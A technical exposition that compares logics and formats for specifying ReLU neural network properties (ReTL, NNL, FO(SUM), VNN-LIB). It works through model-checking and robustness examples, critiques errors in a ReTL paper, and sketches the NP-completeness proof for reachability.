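The formula ∀x.(x ∈ [0, 1]² → ○²x[1] ≤ c), with c free, says that c is an upper bound for the first output on the unit square. Its negation holds when some x in the square gives ○²x[1] > c. Three linear pieces of the running example network meet the square. Eliminating x from their systems leaves c < −24 for two of them and c < −1118/7, about −159.7, for the third. The negation therefore holds exactly when c < −24, so the valid upper bounds are all c ≥ −24.

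The argument depends on the network being fixed. If the weights were variables too, a condition such as wx ≥ 1 would have a curved boundary.

### The Euclidean norm and softmax probabilities

Euclidean distance, or the L2 norm, does not meet this condition. A disc is not a finite union of polyhedra, because the boundary of such a union consists of straight segments and a circle contains none. In the running example, the largest radius at which the origin keeps class 1 is 2/93 in the max norm, 1/45 in the L1 norm and 2/√8109 (about 0.02221) in the L2 norm. The L2 radius is irrational, but linear formulas with rational constants, over a network with rational weights, can only produce rational end points.

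In practice, one can often work around this by using the max and L1 norms. The max-norm ball of radius ε contains the L2 ball of the same radius, which contains the L1 ball. A proof of robustness in the max norm therefore implies robustness in the L2 norm, and a counterexample in the L1 norm refutes robustness in the L2 norm. With many inputs, though, the balls differ greatly in size, and a network may be robust in the L2 norm at radii where the max-norm formula is false.

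Liu and colleagues recognise this limit and restrict their claim about Lipschitz bounds to the L1 and L∞ norms. They also write that ReTL "definitely subsumes Tarski arithmetic", the first-order theory of real numbers with addition and multiplication. This conflicts with the restriction, because Tarski arithmetic contains formulas such as x·x + y·y ≤ 1, which defines a disc and has no counterpart in ReTL.

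Softmax probabilities are further out of reach, since even Tarski arithmetic cannot define the exponential function. Suppose a specification requires a softmax value above 0.9 for class 1 among three classes. With a = y₁ − y₂ and b = y₁ − y₃, this means

exp(−a) + exp(−b) < 1/9

and the boundary of this region is a curve with no straight part. Linear conditions can enclose it from both sides. If a and b are both greater than ln 18, about 2.89, the requirement holds. If either is at most ln 9, about 2.20, it fails. Only outputs between these two conditions remain undecided, and more inequalities would narrow the gap.

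### More than one network

A ReTL formula is about a single network. Bollig defines a language without this restriction, Neural Network Logic (NNL). It is linear real arithmetic with one additional kind of basic formula, N(x₁, …, xₘ) = (y₁, …, yₙ), where N is the name of a network. Several networks can appear in the same formula, so it is easy to state that two of them are equivalent on a set R:

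∀x ∀y ∀y′.((N₁(x) = y ∧ N₂(x) = y′ ∧ x ∈ R) → y and y′ have the same winning classes)

This is useful when someone wants to replace a large network with a smaller one. For example, hidden neurons 1 and 2 of the running network are off throughout the unit square. Deleting them leaves a network with three hidden neurons and the same outputs on the square, so the two networks are equivalent there. They are not equivalent on the whole plane, because at (0, −2) the original's outputs are (−78, −98), which give class 1, while the smaller network's are (−98, −70), which give class 2.

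ReTL can express the same thing if one first merges the two networks into one. The merged network gives both parts the same input and stacks their outputs into one vector of length 4. The specification then compares entries 1 and 2 with entries 3 and 4. If one network has fewer layers, added layers can carry a value v through unchanged as ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v). NNL doesn't need this preparation, but it adds no expressive power over the reals, since Bollig translates every NNL formula for ReLU networks into linear real arithmetic in polynomial time.

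NNL formulas refer only to inputs and outputs, while ReTL formulas can also refer to hidden values with ○x. One can still refer to a hidden layer in NNL by splitting the network in two and naming each part.

Bollig also uses NNL for complete specifications, such as "N computes the maximum of its inputs" or "N sorts its inputs". NNL can also express permutation invariance, which requires the output to stay the same when the inputs are reordered. A network that predicts an election result from the ages of m people should have this property. The formula in the lecture notes lists all m! orderings, but three are enough: the original, the one with the first two entries swapped, and the one with all entries shifted by one place. Repeating these swaps and shifts produces every other ordering.

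The robustness formula in the same notes requires every x in a set R to have the same class as all inputs within distance ε. If R is a connected region such as a box, the formula holds only if all of R has the same class, since each step of at most ε preserves the class. The formula makes sense when R is a finite set of images, which is the case Bollig describes, or consists of regions that lie well apart.

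### Asking about the function or about the weights

Grohe and Steegmans treat a formula as a database query. A query with free variables returns a set, such as the set of bounds c ≥ −24 above, whereas a model checker would return a verdict.

Their black-box language is first-order logic over the reals with a function symbol F for the network. It has no symbols for neurons or weights, so a query has the same answer for any two networks that compute the same function. Unlike ReTL and NNL, it allows products of variables, so it can express the Euclidean norm and the derivative of F. The queries remain decidable. Besides counterfactual explanations, the paper's examples include robustness and the contribution of a single feature, measured by the smallest change to that feature that noticeably alters the output.

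There is a simple question that the black-box language cannot express: is the integral of F from 0 to 1 equal to zero? The proof turns it into a problem of counting. Take two finite sets of points between 0 and 1 with no point in common. Build a function that is zero except for narrow teeth of equal size, pointing up at the points of the first set and down at those of the second. Its integral is zero exactly when the sets have the same number of points. A formula for the integral would therefore also compare the sizes of two arbitrary finite sets, and first-order logic over the reals cannot do this. (The theorem is about one formula that works for all piecewise linear functions. For one fixed network, the statement is simply true or false.)

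In the white-box language, FO(SUM), variables range over the network's neurons, and terms can add, multiply and divide weights. The language can therefore express the integral for any fixed number of layers. In the simplest case, with one input and one hidden layer, the function can bend only where a hidden neuron switches on or off, which is at x = −b/w for a neuron with input weight w and bias b. The formula picks out neighbouring switching points, evaluates the network at both, and adds up the areas of the trapezoids between them. It also divides by the number of duplicates, since two neurons may switch at the same point. Grohe and Steegmans use integrals of this kind to express SHAP scores, a popular measure of how much each feature contributes to an output, for features that are independent and uniformly distributed.

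FO(SUM) can also express questions about the network's structure, such as whether the first hidden layer has more than a million neurons. But it has no recursion, and a formula needs one nested sum for each layer to compute the output. So if the number of layers is unknown, any FO(SUM) formula whose answer depends only on the function F, for networks of every depth, is either always true or always false. For example, no FO(SUM) formula can express F(0) = 0 in this setting. The black-box language can express it with one of its shortest formulas but can't express questions about structure, so neither language contains the other.

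ReTL lies between the two. It has no variables for neurons and cannot count them, but it can refer to hidden values and, with the operator X, apply a layer to any vector. This gives X a use that the paper does not mention. A "useless" neuron, in the terminology of Grohe and Steegmans, is one whose removal barely affects the output for a given input. Let D be the diagonal matrix that sets the entry of one hidden neuron to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Then

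∀x ∀y ∀v.((x ∈ P ∧ y = D○x ∧ v = ○²x) → X(○y = v))

is true if removing that neuron makes no difference anywhere in P. Here v is the normal output, y is the hidden vector without the neuron, and X(○y = v) passes y through the output layer. For neuron 1 or 2 and the unit square, the formula is true. For neuron 3 it is false, as removing that neuron changes the first output at the origin from −26 to 6.

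### VNN-LIB, the format that current tools read

Instead of these logics, most verification tools read VNN-LIB queries, which refer to separate model files. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the current version on 14 December 2025. Version 1.0 allowed only a single network with one input and one output. It also had no official grammar, and according to Roy and colleagues, different tools ended up with incompatible variants.

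The following query concerns the robustness, at the origin, of the network in the running example. It would come after a line with the version number. Numbering starts at 0, so Y[0] is the output for class 1.

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (>= X[0] -0.02))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.02))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.02))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.02))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
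```

The assertions contain no quantifiers, but Roy and colleagues interpret a query as asking whether some assignment of values to the inputs makes all assertions hold. Every query thus has one implicit "there exists" in front and belongs to Σ1. To prove a universal property, users assert its negation, and the property holds if the tool answers "unsatisfiable". The tool should give that answer here, because y₁ − y₂ is at least 2 − 93·0.02 = 0.14 in the square. With 0.03 in place of 0.02, it should return a counterexample.

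A query can express properties that involve two inputs to the same network, such as injectivity, fairness and monotonicity (larger inputs never give smaller outputs). It does this by declaring a second network equal to the first, with its own input variable. It can also declare two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after its weights are rounded. With version 1.0, users had to merge such networks into one file. Roy and colleagues object that tools then could not reuse what they had learned about one copy when analysing the other, and that the merged file was not the one in use.

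Surjectivity and the common output bound still cannot be expressed as VNN-LIB queries because they alternate quantifiers. Daggitt (2024) describes a compiler that turns specifications written in a richer logic into VNN-LIB queries. Such a compiler can combine the answers to several queries with "and", "or" and "not", but this alone does not produce a "for all" inside a "there exists".

VNN-LIB supports more arithmetic than ReTL. Its grammar allows products of variables, so a query can state a Euclidean distance. A model file may also end in softmax, in which case the outputs in the query are probabilities. There may be no tool that can answer such a query, however. Version 2.0 therefore defines sublanguages for tools with different abilities, and conforming tools have a command that reports what they support. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports and lets users search for a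 suitable tool.

Number types are also explicit. A standard query refers to the floating-point numbers the network normally uses. The type `real` in the example lets the tool calculate with exact real numbers instead, as ReTL does, but the verdict may then not hold for the rounded computation.

| Language | What a formula can refer to | Several networks | Quantifiers | Products of variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
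| ReTL | inputs, hidden values, outputs, single layers | no | over real vectors | no |
| NNL | inputs and outputs | yes | over real numbers | no |
| Black-box language | inputs and outputs | no | over real numbers | yes |
| FO(SUM) | neurons and weights | no | over neurons | yes |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | inputs, outputs, declared hidden values | yes | one implicit "there exists" | yes |

### The properties people care about most

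None of these languages can define the set of pictures that show a dog. Bollig correctly replies that robustness, fairness and requirements on controllers can be formalised, but these three examples do not answer the objection equally well.

The robustness and fairness formulas above restrict how a network's answers relate to each other but don't require the answers to be right. A network that gives every input the same class satisfies both. Robustness is tied a little more closely to correctness, because a person has labelled the picture at the centre of the ball. If the label is "dog" and the formula is true for that class, the network classifies every picture in the ball as a dog. This is only desirable if the ball is small enough to contain only pictures of dogs, and a ball that small leaves out the same dog photographed from the other side. The fairness formula changes only the sensitive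 feature, so it does not detect a network that infers that feature from others, such as an address.

A formula can include several networks, so a trained classifier can take the place of the missing definition. For example, a formula can state that a small network chooses "dog" whenever a large one does. If the large network mistakes a wolf for a dog, the small one must make the same mistake to satisfy the formula.

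The reply is strongest for controllers. Their inputs are often measured quantities such as speed or distance, so the requirement can be a linear inequality. "If the obstacle is less than 20 metres away and the speed is above 10 metres per second, choose the brake" has the same form as the paper's example about inputs whose second feature exceeds 5. A formula can then specify the correct action for every input in a region without human labels. But it covers only one decision at a time, and whether the vehicle stops before it reaches the obstacle also depends on its physics and on every later decision.

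## How does the model-checking procedure work?

Liu and colleagues give an algorithm for ReTL formulas with at most two blocks of quantifiers. It works directly on Π2 formulas and searches for a counterexample, which here consists of values for the "for all" block for which no values of the "there exists" block work. We can follow the steps with a formula about the running network:

∀c ∈ R.∃x ∈ R².(x ∈ [0, 1]² ∧ ○²x[1] > c)

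The formula means that the first output has no upper bound on the unit square, so for every number c, some input in the square produces a first output greater than c. We already know that this is false because the first output never exceeds −24 there, but the algorithm has to determine this from the weights.

### From one formula to many linear systems

The translator first replaces ○²x with explicit arithmetic, which leaves ReLU as the only nonlinear operation. The algorithm then rewrites the part after the quantifiers as a disjunction ψ₁ ∨ … ∨ ψₘ, where each ψᵢ is a conjunction of comparisons. It eliminates negation by rewriting comparisons between numbers, so ¬(a > b) becomes a ≤ b. It splits comparisons between vectors into comparisons between their entries. For vectors of length 2, u ≠ v becomes four alternatives: u[1] > v[1], u[1] < v[1], u[2] > v[2] or u[2] < v[2]. Our example is already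 a single conjunction.

This rewriting can make the formula exponentially longer, because a conjunction of n two-way choices becomes a disjunction with 2ⁿ parts. The paper's complexity analysis omits this growth. It makes little difference for specifications as short as those in the paper's experiments.

Next, the algorithm merges the vectors in each quantifier block into one. The injectivity formula starts with ∀x ∀x′, where both vectors have two entries. The merged vector y has four entries, and multiplying it by constant matrices recovers the originals: x = (I 0)y and x′ = (0 I)y, where I is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Every Π2 formula then has the form ∀y ∃x.(ψ₁ ∨ … ∨ ψₘ), with one vector for each block. In our example, y is the number c.

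ReLU elimination comes next. Suppose ReLU(t) occurs in the formula and t has n entries. For every subset U of {1, …, n}, let E_U be the diagonal matrix with a 1 in place j if j belongs to U and a 0 otherwise. The algorithm makes one copy of the system for each U. In that copy it writes E_U t in place of ReLU(t) and adds two constraints:

E_U t ≥ 0 and (I − E_U)t ≤ 0

The first constraint requires the sum for each neuron in U to be at least 0, and the second requires the sum for every other neuron to be at most 0. Under these conditions, E_U t equals ReLU(t). At the origin of the running network, for example, t is (−10, −3, 4, 6, 1). Only the subset {3, 4, 5} meets both constraints, and it gives the correct hidden vector, (0, 0, 4, 6, 1). If a neuron's sum is exactly 0, the neuron may be in U or not, and the result is 0 either way.

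In a deeper network, the algorithm chooses a subset for every hidden layer, starting with the first. A formula with n ReLUs produces 2ⁿ systems. A formula that applies the network to two inputs has twice as many ReLUs, so on the running network the injectivity formula gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets for each of the four alternatives in ○²x ≠ ○²x′, or 4,096 systems. The part x = x′ adds one more, for a total of 4,097.

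Our example needs only 32. The system for U = {3, 4, 5} consists of these inequalities:

- 6x₁ − 7x₂ − 10 ≤ 0 and −7x₁ + x₂ − 3 ≤ 0, so neurons 1 and 2 are off;
- 7x₁ + 5x₂ + 4 ≥ 0, −7x₁ + x₂ + 6 ≥ 0 and 9x₁ − 6x₂ + 1 ≥ 0, so neurons 3, 4 and 5 are on;
- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1;
- −156x₁ + 12x₂ − 26 > c.

Other encodings avoid the copies. Bollig's polynomial-size translation keeps each neuron's choice between "on" and "off" in the formula as an "or", but deciding the formula still requires handling the five choices. Liu and colleagues mention another method by Lomuscio and Maganti that uses a very large constant in place of infinity, but they prefer separate systems because the next step works on plain linear inequalities.

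### Parameterised emptiness

Each system now contains unknowns x, which belong to "there exists", and parameters y, which belong to "for all". Parameterised emptiness is the problem of finding all values of y for which no x solves the system. A small example has one unknown and one parameter:

x ≥ y

x ≤ 3

If y is 2, then x = 2.5 is a solution, but if y is 4, there is no solution. The answer to the parameterised emptiness problem is the set of all y > 3.

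One of the two ways to calculate this answer is projection, which removes x by comparing its lower bounds with its upper bounds. Here the only lower bound is y and the only upper bound is 3, so a suitable x exists exactly when y ≤ 3. The complement is y > 3.

The other method uses Farkas' lemma. If a system of linear inequalities has no solution, the lemma guarantees that some of them can be multiplied by non-negative numbers and added so that the unknowns cancel and a false statement remains, such as 0 ≥ 1. For equations, the multipliers may also be negative. Here, the second line can be written as −x ≥ −3. Adding it to the first gives 0 ≥ y − 3, which is false exactly when y > 3. The two methods are closely related, since every inequality that projection leaves is such a sum.

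Liu and colleagues use the second method in geometric form. They write the system as Mx ∼ z, where z = Ny + b contains the parameters and ∼ lists the relation signs. The range of M is the set of all vectors Mx, so the system has a solution exactly when the range contains a vector v with v ∼ z. The Moore–Penrose inverse of M, a generalised inverse, then turns v back into an x. In the small example, M is the column (1, −1), z is (y, −3) and the range consists of all vectors (s, −s). For y = 2, the range contains (2.5, −2.5), whose entries are at least 2 and −3 respectively, which gives x = 2.5.

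Geometrically, the multipliers from Farkas' lemma form a vector w, and x cancels exactly when w is orthogonal to the range. In the example, w = (1, 1) is such a vector, and w·z = y − 3 is positive for y > 3. In general, finitely many vectors w are enough, so the parameters without a solution form a finite union of half-spaces, one for each w.

If the sum includes a strict inequality, it becomes 0 > w·z, which is a contradiction even when w·z is 0. The paper's formula chooses between the strict and non-strict cases once, according to the relation signs in the whole system, but the right choice depends on which inequalities w uses. For example, the system x₁ > 0, x₂ ≥ y, x₂ ≤ 3 still has the solution (1, 3) when y = 3, because its strict inequality doesn't involve x₂.

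A more important problem is that Section 4.1 of the paper wrongly claims that the set of parameters without a solution is "finitely representable", meaning that it consists of all combinations of some fixed vectors with coefficients that satisfy a system of linear inequalities. Such a set is always convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. But if we add a third line, x ≤ 2y, to the small example, a solution x exists exactly when 0 ≤ y ≤ 3, so the parameters without a solution are y < 0 and y > 3. This set contains −1 and 4 but not 1, so it isn't convex and can't be finitely representable.

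The first example in that section of the paper has a similar mistake. It multiplies x by 0, so the inequality only compares 0 with the entries of a parameter vector y. The printed answer contains only vectors without negative entries, but it should also include (1, −1), because 0 is smaller than 1 and the system therefore has no solution for that vector either.

Theorem 11 correctly describes the shape of the complement, the set of parameters for which a solution exists. It uses the term "polyhedral cone", but the usual term is "polyhedron", since a set such as 0 ≤ y ≤ 3 is not a cone.

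### A common point is a counterexample

We can now solve the parameterised emptiness problem for the formula about the unit square. In the system for {3, 4, 5}, only the last inequality contains c. Add to it twice the inequality 9x₁ − 6x₂ + 1 ≥ 0 and 138 times the inequality x₁ ≥ 0:

−156x₁ + 12x₂ − 26 + 2(9x₁ − 6x₂ + 1) + 138x₁ = −24

Both unknowns cancel and −24 > c remains. So if c is −24 or more, no x solves the system. If c is smaller, (0, 1/6) is a solution, because the first output is −24 there. Similar sums settle the other systems:

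| Neurons in U | A suitable x exists for | No suitable x exists for |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | c < −24 | c ≥ −24 |
| 3, 4 | c < −24 | c ≥ −24 |
| 3, 5 | c < −1118/7 | c ≥ −1118/7 |
| the other 29 subsets | no c | every c |

None of the 29 subsets can occur in the square. Neurons 1 and 2 are off and neuron 3 is on throughout the square, which rules out 28 of them. The remaining one, {3}, requires neurons 4 and 5 to both be off. Their sign constraints then imply x₂ ≥ 61/33, but x₂ is at most 1 in the square.

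The formula joins the 32 systems with "or", so a value of c satisfies it if at least one system has a solution. A counterexample must therefore lie in every set in the last column. The values common to all these sets are c ≥ −24, so the algorithm can return c = −24 as a counterexample and report that the formula is false.

The same result settles a Σ2 formula, because the algorithm checks those by negation. Our example is the negation of the common output bound from the previous section:

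∃c ∈ R.∀x ∈ R².(x ∈ [0, 1]² → ○²x[1] ≤ c)

This formula is therefore true, with −24 as a witness for c.

### Local robustness at the origin

Consider the part of the robustness formula that says class 1 scores at least as high as class 2 near the origin:

∀x ∈ R².(‖x‖∞ < ε → ○²x[2] ≤ ○²x[1])

The formula has no "there exists" block. A counterexample is an x within distance ε for which class 2 scores higher, and the algorithm can search for one in each of the 32 patterns separately. If we do not fix ε, this becomes a parameterised emptiness problem with the unknown x and the parameter ε. Its solution is the set of all radii for which the formula is true.

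Most patterns can be ruled out immediately. If both coordinates change by less than ε, neuron 5's sum, 9x₁ − 6x₂ + 1, stays above 1 − 15ε, so the neuron can't switch off while ε is at most 1/15. The table gives the same limit for all five neurons.

| Neuron | Sum at the origin | Largest change in the sum | No switch for ε up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 13ε | 10/13 ≈ 0.77 |
| 2 | −3 | 8ε | 3/8 = 0.375 |
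| 3 | 4 | 12ε | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 8ε | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 15ε | 1/15 ≈ 0.067 |

For ε up to 1/15, only the pattern with neurons 3, 4 and 5 on can occur, and the other 31 systems have no solution. In this pattern the difference y₁ − y₂ is 2 − 90x₁ + 3x₂. A counterexample must satisfy three inequalities:

- 90x₁ − 3x₂ > 2, so class 2 scores higher;
- x₁ < ε;
- −x₂ < ε.

The other two bounds on x aren't needed here. Multiplying the second inequality by 90 and the third by 3 and adding the results gives 90x₁ − 3x₂ < 93ε. Combined with the first inequality, this gives 2 < 93ε. So there is no counterexample if ε is at most 2/93 (about 0.0215), the radius given in the previous section. If ε is larger, points just inside the corner (ε, −ε) are counterexamples. For example, when ε = 0.022, the difference at (0.0219, −0.0219) is about −0.037.

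The multipliers 1, 90 and 3 are a certificate for this pattern, because anyone can check the addition without trusting the program that found them. The rows of the table above are sums of the same kind, so they certify the other patterns.

The paper's full formula is also true if class 2 scores at least as high as class 1 everywhere in the ball. This doesn't change the result, because class 1 scores 2 higher at the origin. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the prototype reported the formula as true for ε = 0.01 and false for ε = 0.025, which agrees with the calculation.

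### Negating one constraint per system

In the unit-square example, c was a single number and the common points were easy to see. With several parameters, finding a common point is harder because the parameters without a solution form a union of half-spaces rather than a single convex set. Section 6.2 of the paper therefore works with the complements of these unions.

For each system, the parameters for which a solution exists form a polyhedron. A counterexample is a point outside all these polyhedra, so it must violate at least one constraint of each. The algorithm therefore selects one constraint from each polyhedron, negates it, and checks whether some point satisfies all the negated constraints. If so, that point is a counterexample and the algorithm stops. If not, it tries the next selection. If every selection fails, the formula is true.

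Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three systems. An equation counts as two inequalities, since a value can violate it by being either too high or too low. The systems therefore offer 2, 2 and 4 choices, which makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 selections. The paper's EXPSPACE bound depends on the algorithm having to store only the current selection.

The method is correct if the constraints involve only y, but the constraints from Theorem 11 also involve x. The theorem describes the points of S as combinations of vectors, with one group of coefficients for y and another for x. The vectors for the second group are all zero, so these coefficients never change the point. They matter only in the constraints, where they represent the solution x that is supposed to exist.

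A very simple formula is enough to see what goes wrong:

∀y ∈ R.∃x ∈ R.x > y

It is true, because x = y + 1 always works. There is no ReLU in it, so there is only one system, x > y. The calculation has four steps:

1. Theorem 11 describes S as the set of all numbers a·1 + a′·0 whose coefficients satisfy a′ > a. The coefficient a stands for y and a′ stands for x. Every real number belongs to S, since one can always choose a′ = a + 1.
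2. There is one constraint, a′ > a, and hence only one selection. Its negation is a′ ≤ a.
3. The negated constraint has a solution, for example a = 0 and a′ = 0.
4. The algorithm reports the point a·1 + a′·0 = 0 as a counterexample and declares the formula false.

But y = 0 is not a counterexample, since x = 1 is greater than 0. (The inequality in the printed proof of Theorem 11 has its sides the other way round. This looks like a slip, and with a > a′ in step 1 the pair a = 0, a′ = 0 leads to the same false report.)

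The error comes from the claim in section 6.2 that a vector belongs to the set of parameters without a solution if and only if its coefficients violate some constraint of the complement. This would be right if every vector had only one set of coefficients, but here the number 0 has many, including (0, 1), which satisfies the constraint, and (0, 0), which violates it. Every choice of a′ must violate the constraint for y to be a counterexample, but the algorithm requires only one to do so. It therefore looks for a y with ∃x.¬(x > y), when it should look for one with ¬∃x.(x > y).

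The paper's illustration doesn't show this problem. Each of its three sets has three generating vectors and three coefficients. If the vectors are linearly independent, each point has exactly one set of coefficients and the negation is correct. Formulas with a single block of quantifiers also avoid the problem, as long as the algorithm handles them as in the robustness example. The problem arises when a "there exists" remains inside a "for all", the case that distinguishes the paper from earlier work.

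The prototype probably does not follow the text literally. Its boundedness experiment uses the formula with the quantifiers swapped, which is true for every network:

∀x ∈ R².∃c ∈ R.(x ∈ [0, 1]² → ○²x[1] ≤ c)

The prototype gave the correct verdict for every network on which it finished in time, but the procedure as written would have found the formula false for all of them. In the running network, the origin lies in the square, so the algorithm can negate the alternatives that place x outside. For 31 subsets it can negate a sign constraint that the origin violates, and for {3, 4, 5} it can negate −26 ≤ c by choosing c = −27. These negations all hold together, so the algorithm would report the origin as a counterexample. The same construction works for any input in the square and any network. So either the prototype contains a step that the paper leaves out, or it uses a different method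 for such formulas.

### Projecting before negating

The fix is to remove the coefficients for x before negating anything. In the small example, this means projecting the constraint a′ > a onto a. Since a′ has a lower bound but no upper bound, every a has some a′ that satisfies the constraint, so no constraint on a remains. S is then the whole real line, which leaves nothing to negate, and the algorithm finds no counterexample, which is correct because the formula is true.

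For the formula from the experiment, the unknown is c. In the system for a subset U, c has to be at least the first output. This is again only a lower bound, so projection deletes it and leaves the sign constraints for U. A counterexample would have to be an input in the square that violates at least one sign constraint for every subset. No such input exists, because every input has an activation pattern, so the algorithm correctly finds the formula true.

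Once x is eliminated, each polyhedron's constraints involve only y, and the rest of section 6.2 works as described. Bollig uses the same order in his decision procedure for linear real arithmetic. To handle a negated "there exists", he first deletes the track that holds the quantified variable's digits, then complements the automaton.

Treating the Farkas multipliers as extra unknowns would avoid projection but make the problem nonlinear. A counterexample would then be a y together with a refutation w for every system, and the condition on w contains the product w·(Ny + b), in which both w and y are unknown. The problem becomes linear again only if one lists the possible vectors w in advance, which amounts to projection.

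The extra step can greatly increase the number of inequalities. If half of n inequalities give lower bounds on a variable and the other half give upper bounds, removing that variable produces n²/4 new inequalities, and the algorithm must repeat this for every entry of x. Many of the new inequalities are usually redundant, but the paper's estimate of the required memory doesn't include this growth.

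Methods for reducing the work of quantifier elimination existed long before ReTL. Monniaux's algorithm, presented in *A Quantifier Elimination Algorithm for Linear Real Arithmetic* (2008), uses two subroutines: a satisfiability solver for linear arithmetic, which finds values that make a quantifier-free formula true, and a program for projecting polyhedra. Good software for both was already available. Monniaux compared the algorithm with several other implementations on random formulas and on examples from program analysis. Each of the others failed on some examples that the new algorithm solved easily.

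With these two subroutines, a checker doesn't have to project all 32 systems in the unit-square example. It can first use the solver to find any c and x that satisfy the part after the quantifiers. Suppose the solver returns c = −100 and x = (0, 0). This x has the pattern {3, 4, 5}, so the checker projects that one system, which shows that a suitable x exists for every c < −24. It then runs the solver again to look for a pair with c ≥ −24. There is none, so every such c is a counterexample and no further projection is needed. The second query still covers all 32 patterns, but it is purely existential, so the solver can answer it without writing out a separate system for each pattern.

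## How hard is checking with one kind of quantifier?

When a formula has only one block of quantifiers, the checker has no parameters to project onto, so it only has to find out whether at least one of many linear systems has a solution. The network in the running example gives 32 systems, but a network with 300 hidden neurons gives 2³⁰⁰. Probably no algorithm can avoid going through exponentially many cases, because checking is NP-complete for Σ1 formulas and coNP-complete for Π1 formulas. Liu and colleagues claim that checking is harder, PSPACE-complete for both classes, but their argument doesn't support this.

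### Guessing the activation pattern

To show that a problem is in NP, we need a short certificate for every "yes". *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) uses the activation pattern as the certificate for output reachability. It gives each neuron's output its own auxiliary variable h, so a neuron's sum z contains only variables from the previous layer. As in ReLU elimination, the pattern then fixes the sign of every z, and h equals z for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one.

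The auxiliary variables keep the description about as small as the network. Without them, the description would have to nest each layer's ReLUs inside the next layer's. For ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, the expression for the output would then contain every first-layer sum 100⁹ times.

With the pattern fixed, all constraints are linear, so linear programming can solve the system in polynomial time. Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear inequalities. A network with 300 hidden neurons has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, but each pattern is 300 bits long.

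The pattern (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) is a certificate for the claim that some input in the unit square gets class 2 on the running network. Linear programs don't allow strict inequalities such as y₂ > y₁, so we maximise y₂ − y₁ under the other constraints and check whether the result is positive. The maximum is 85, at (1, 1), where the outputs are −170 and −85. If a formula contains several strict comparisons, we add a single variable s, require every strict difference to be at least s and s to be at most 1, then maximise s and check whether the result is positive.

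ReTL formulas can also contain "or" and apply the network to several vectors. The certificate then needs a pattern for each application and a record of which side of each "or" holds. This avoids writing out the disjunctive form from the previous section, which can be exponentially long.

Negation causes no difficulty either. A network has exactly one output for each input, so "the output for x is not y" means that the output is some z different from y, which is again an existential statement. Bollig uses this step to show that the existential part of Neural Network Logic is in NP.

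A Π1 formula is false exactly when its negation, a Σ1 formula, is true. Every false Π1 formula therefore has a short certificate of its falsity, which puts the problem in coNP. True Π1 formulas may not have short proofs. The robustness proof for the running network needed a refutation for each of the 32 patterns, although a few shared inequalities covered most of them. The problem is also coNP-hard, so if every true Π1 formula had a short proof of any kind, NP would equal coNP.

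### Why an input was not a good enough certificate

Katz and co-authors, who introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017, had already claimed that reachability is NP-complete. According to Sälzer and Lange, the 2017 proof used the input as the certificate, so one would guess a vector x, run the network on it and check the output. Running the network is fast, but x consists of real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits. The proof did not show that every reachable output has a certificate short enough to write down.

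Guessing the pattern instead of the input avoids this problem. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) later showed that it also supplies the missing bound. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose numerators and denominators have polynomially many digits, so inputs can serve as certificates after all.

An example from the ReTL experiments shows where such witnesses come from. For the formula that asks for a tie with x[1] < 5, the prototype of Liu and colleagues returned a decimal vector on the running network that lies within 10⁻⁸ of (−13/37, −64/37). This point solves two equations:

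6x₁ − 7x₂ = 10

−62x₁ + 23x₂ = −18

The first equation sets neuron 1's sum to exactly 0. The second sets the outputs equal while neurons 4 and 5 are on. The determinant of the system is 6·23 − 7·62 = −296, so the denominators in its solution must divide 296. With more unknowns and equations, the number of digits in the determinant still grows only polynomially.

One might also try to prove membership in NP with integer programming, using a 0/1 variable to switch each neuron on or off, but Sälzer and Lange point out that this encoding needs a bound on the size of every neuron's sum. Such bounds always exist if the formula restricts each input to an interval, but the tie formula only requires x[1] < 5 and leaves x[2] free.

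### A Boolean formula as a network

For hardness, Sälzer and Lange reduce 3SAT to reachability. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a Boolean formula made of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. Bollig presents the reduction with this example:

(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₂ ∨ X₃ ∨ X₄)

The network has an input xᵢ for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the values of the three literals in a clause, the network computes

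1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃)

When all three literals are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and the result is 0. When at least one literal is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the result is 1. A negated variable enters as 1 − xᵢ, which only changes a weight and the bias. Adding up the three clauses gives an output y that counts how many of them the assignment satisfies:

y = 3 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) − ReLU(x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

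| Input | ReLU for clause 1 | ReLU for clause 2 | ReLU for clause 3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The third row is a satisfying assignment. The construction isn't finished, because when every variable is ½, as in the last row, the three literals of any clause add up to 1.5 and the clause counts as satisfied. This would happen even with all eight possible clauses over three variables, though no true/false assignment satisfies all of them.

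The network therefore needs a second gadget, which is zero only at 0 and 1:

bool(r) = ReLU(r − ½) + ReLU(½ − r) − ½

The two ReLUs add up to the distance between r and ½, and this distance is exactly ½ only for r = 0 and r = 1. If each input gets such a gadget with its own output, the example becomes a network with 4 inputs, 11 hidden neurons and 5 outputs. The Boolean formula is satisfiable exactly when this network satisfies

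∃x ∈ R⁴.○²x = (3, 0, 0, 0, 0)

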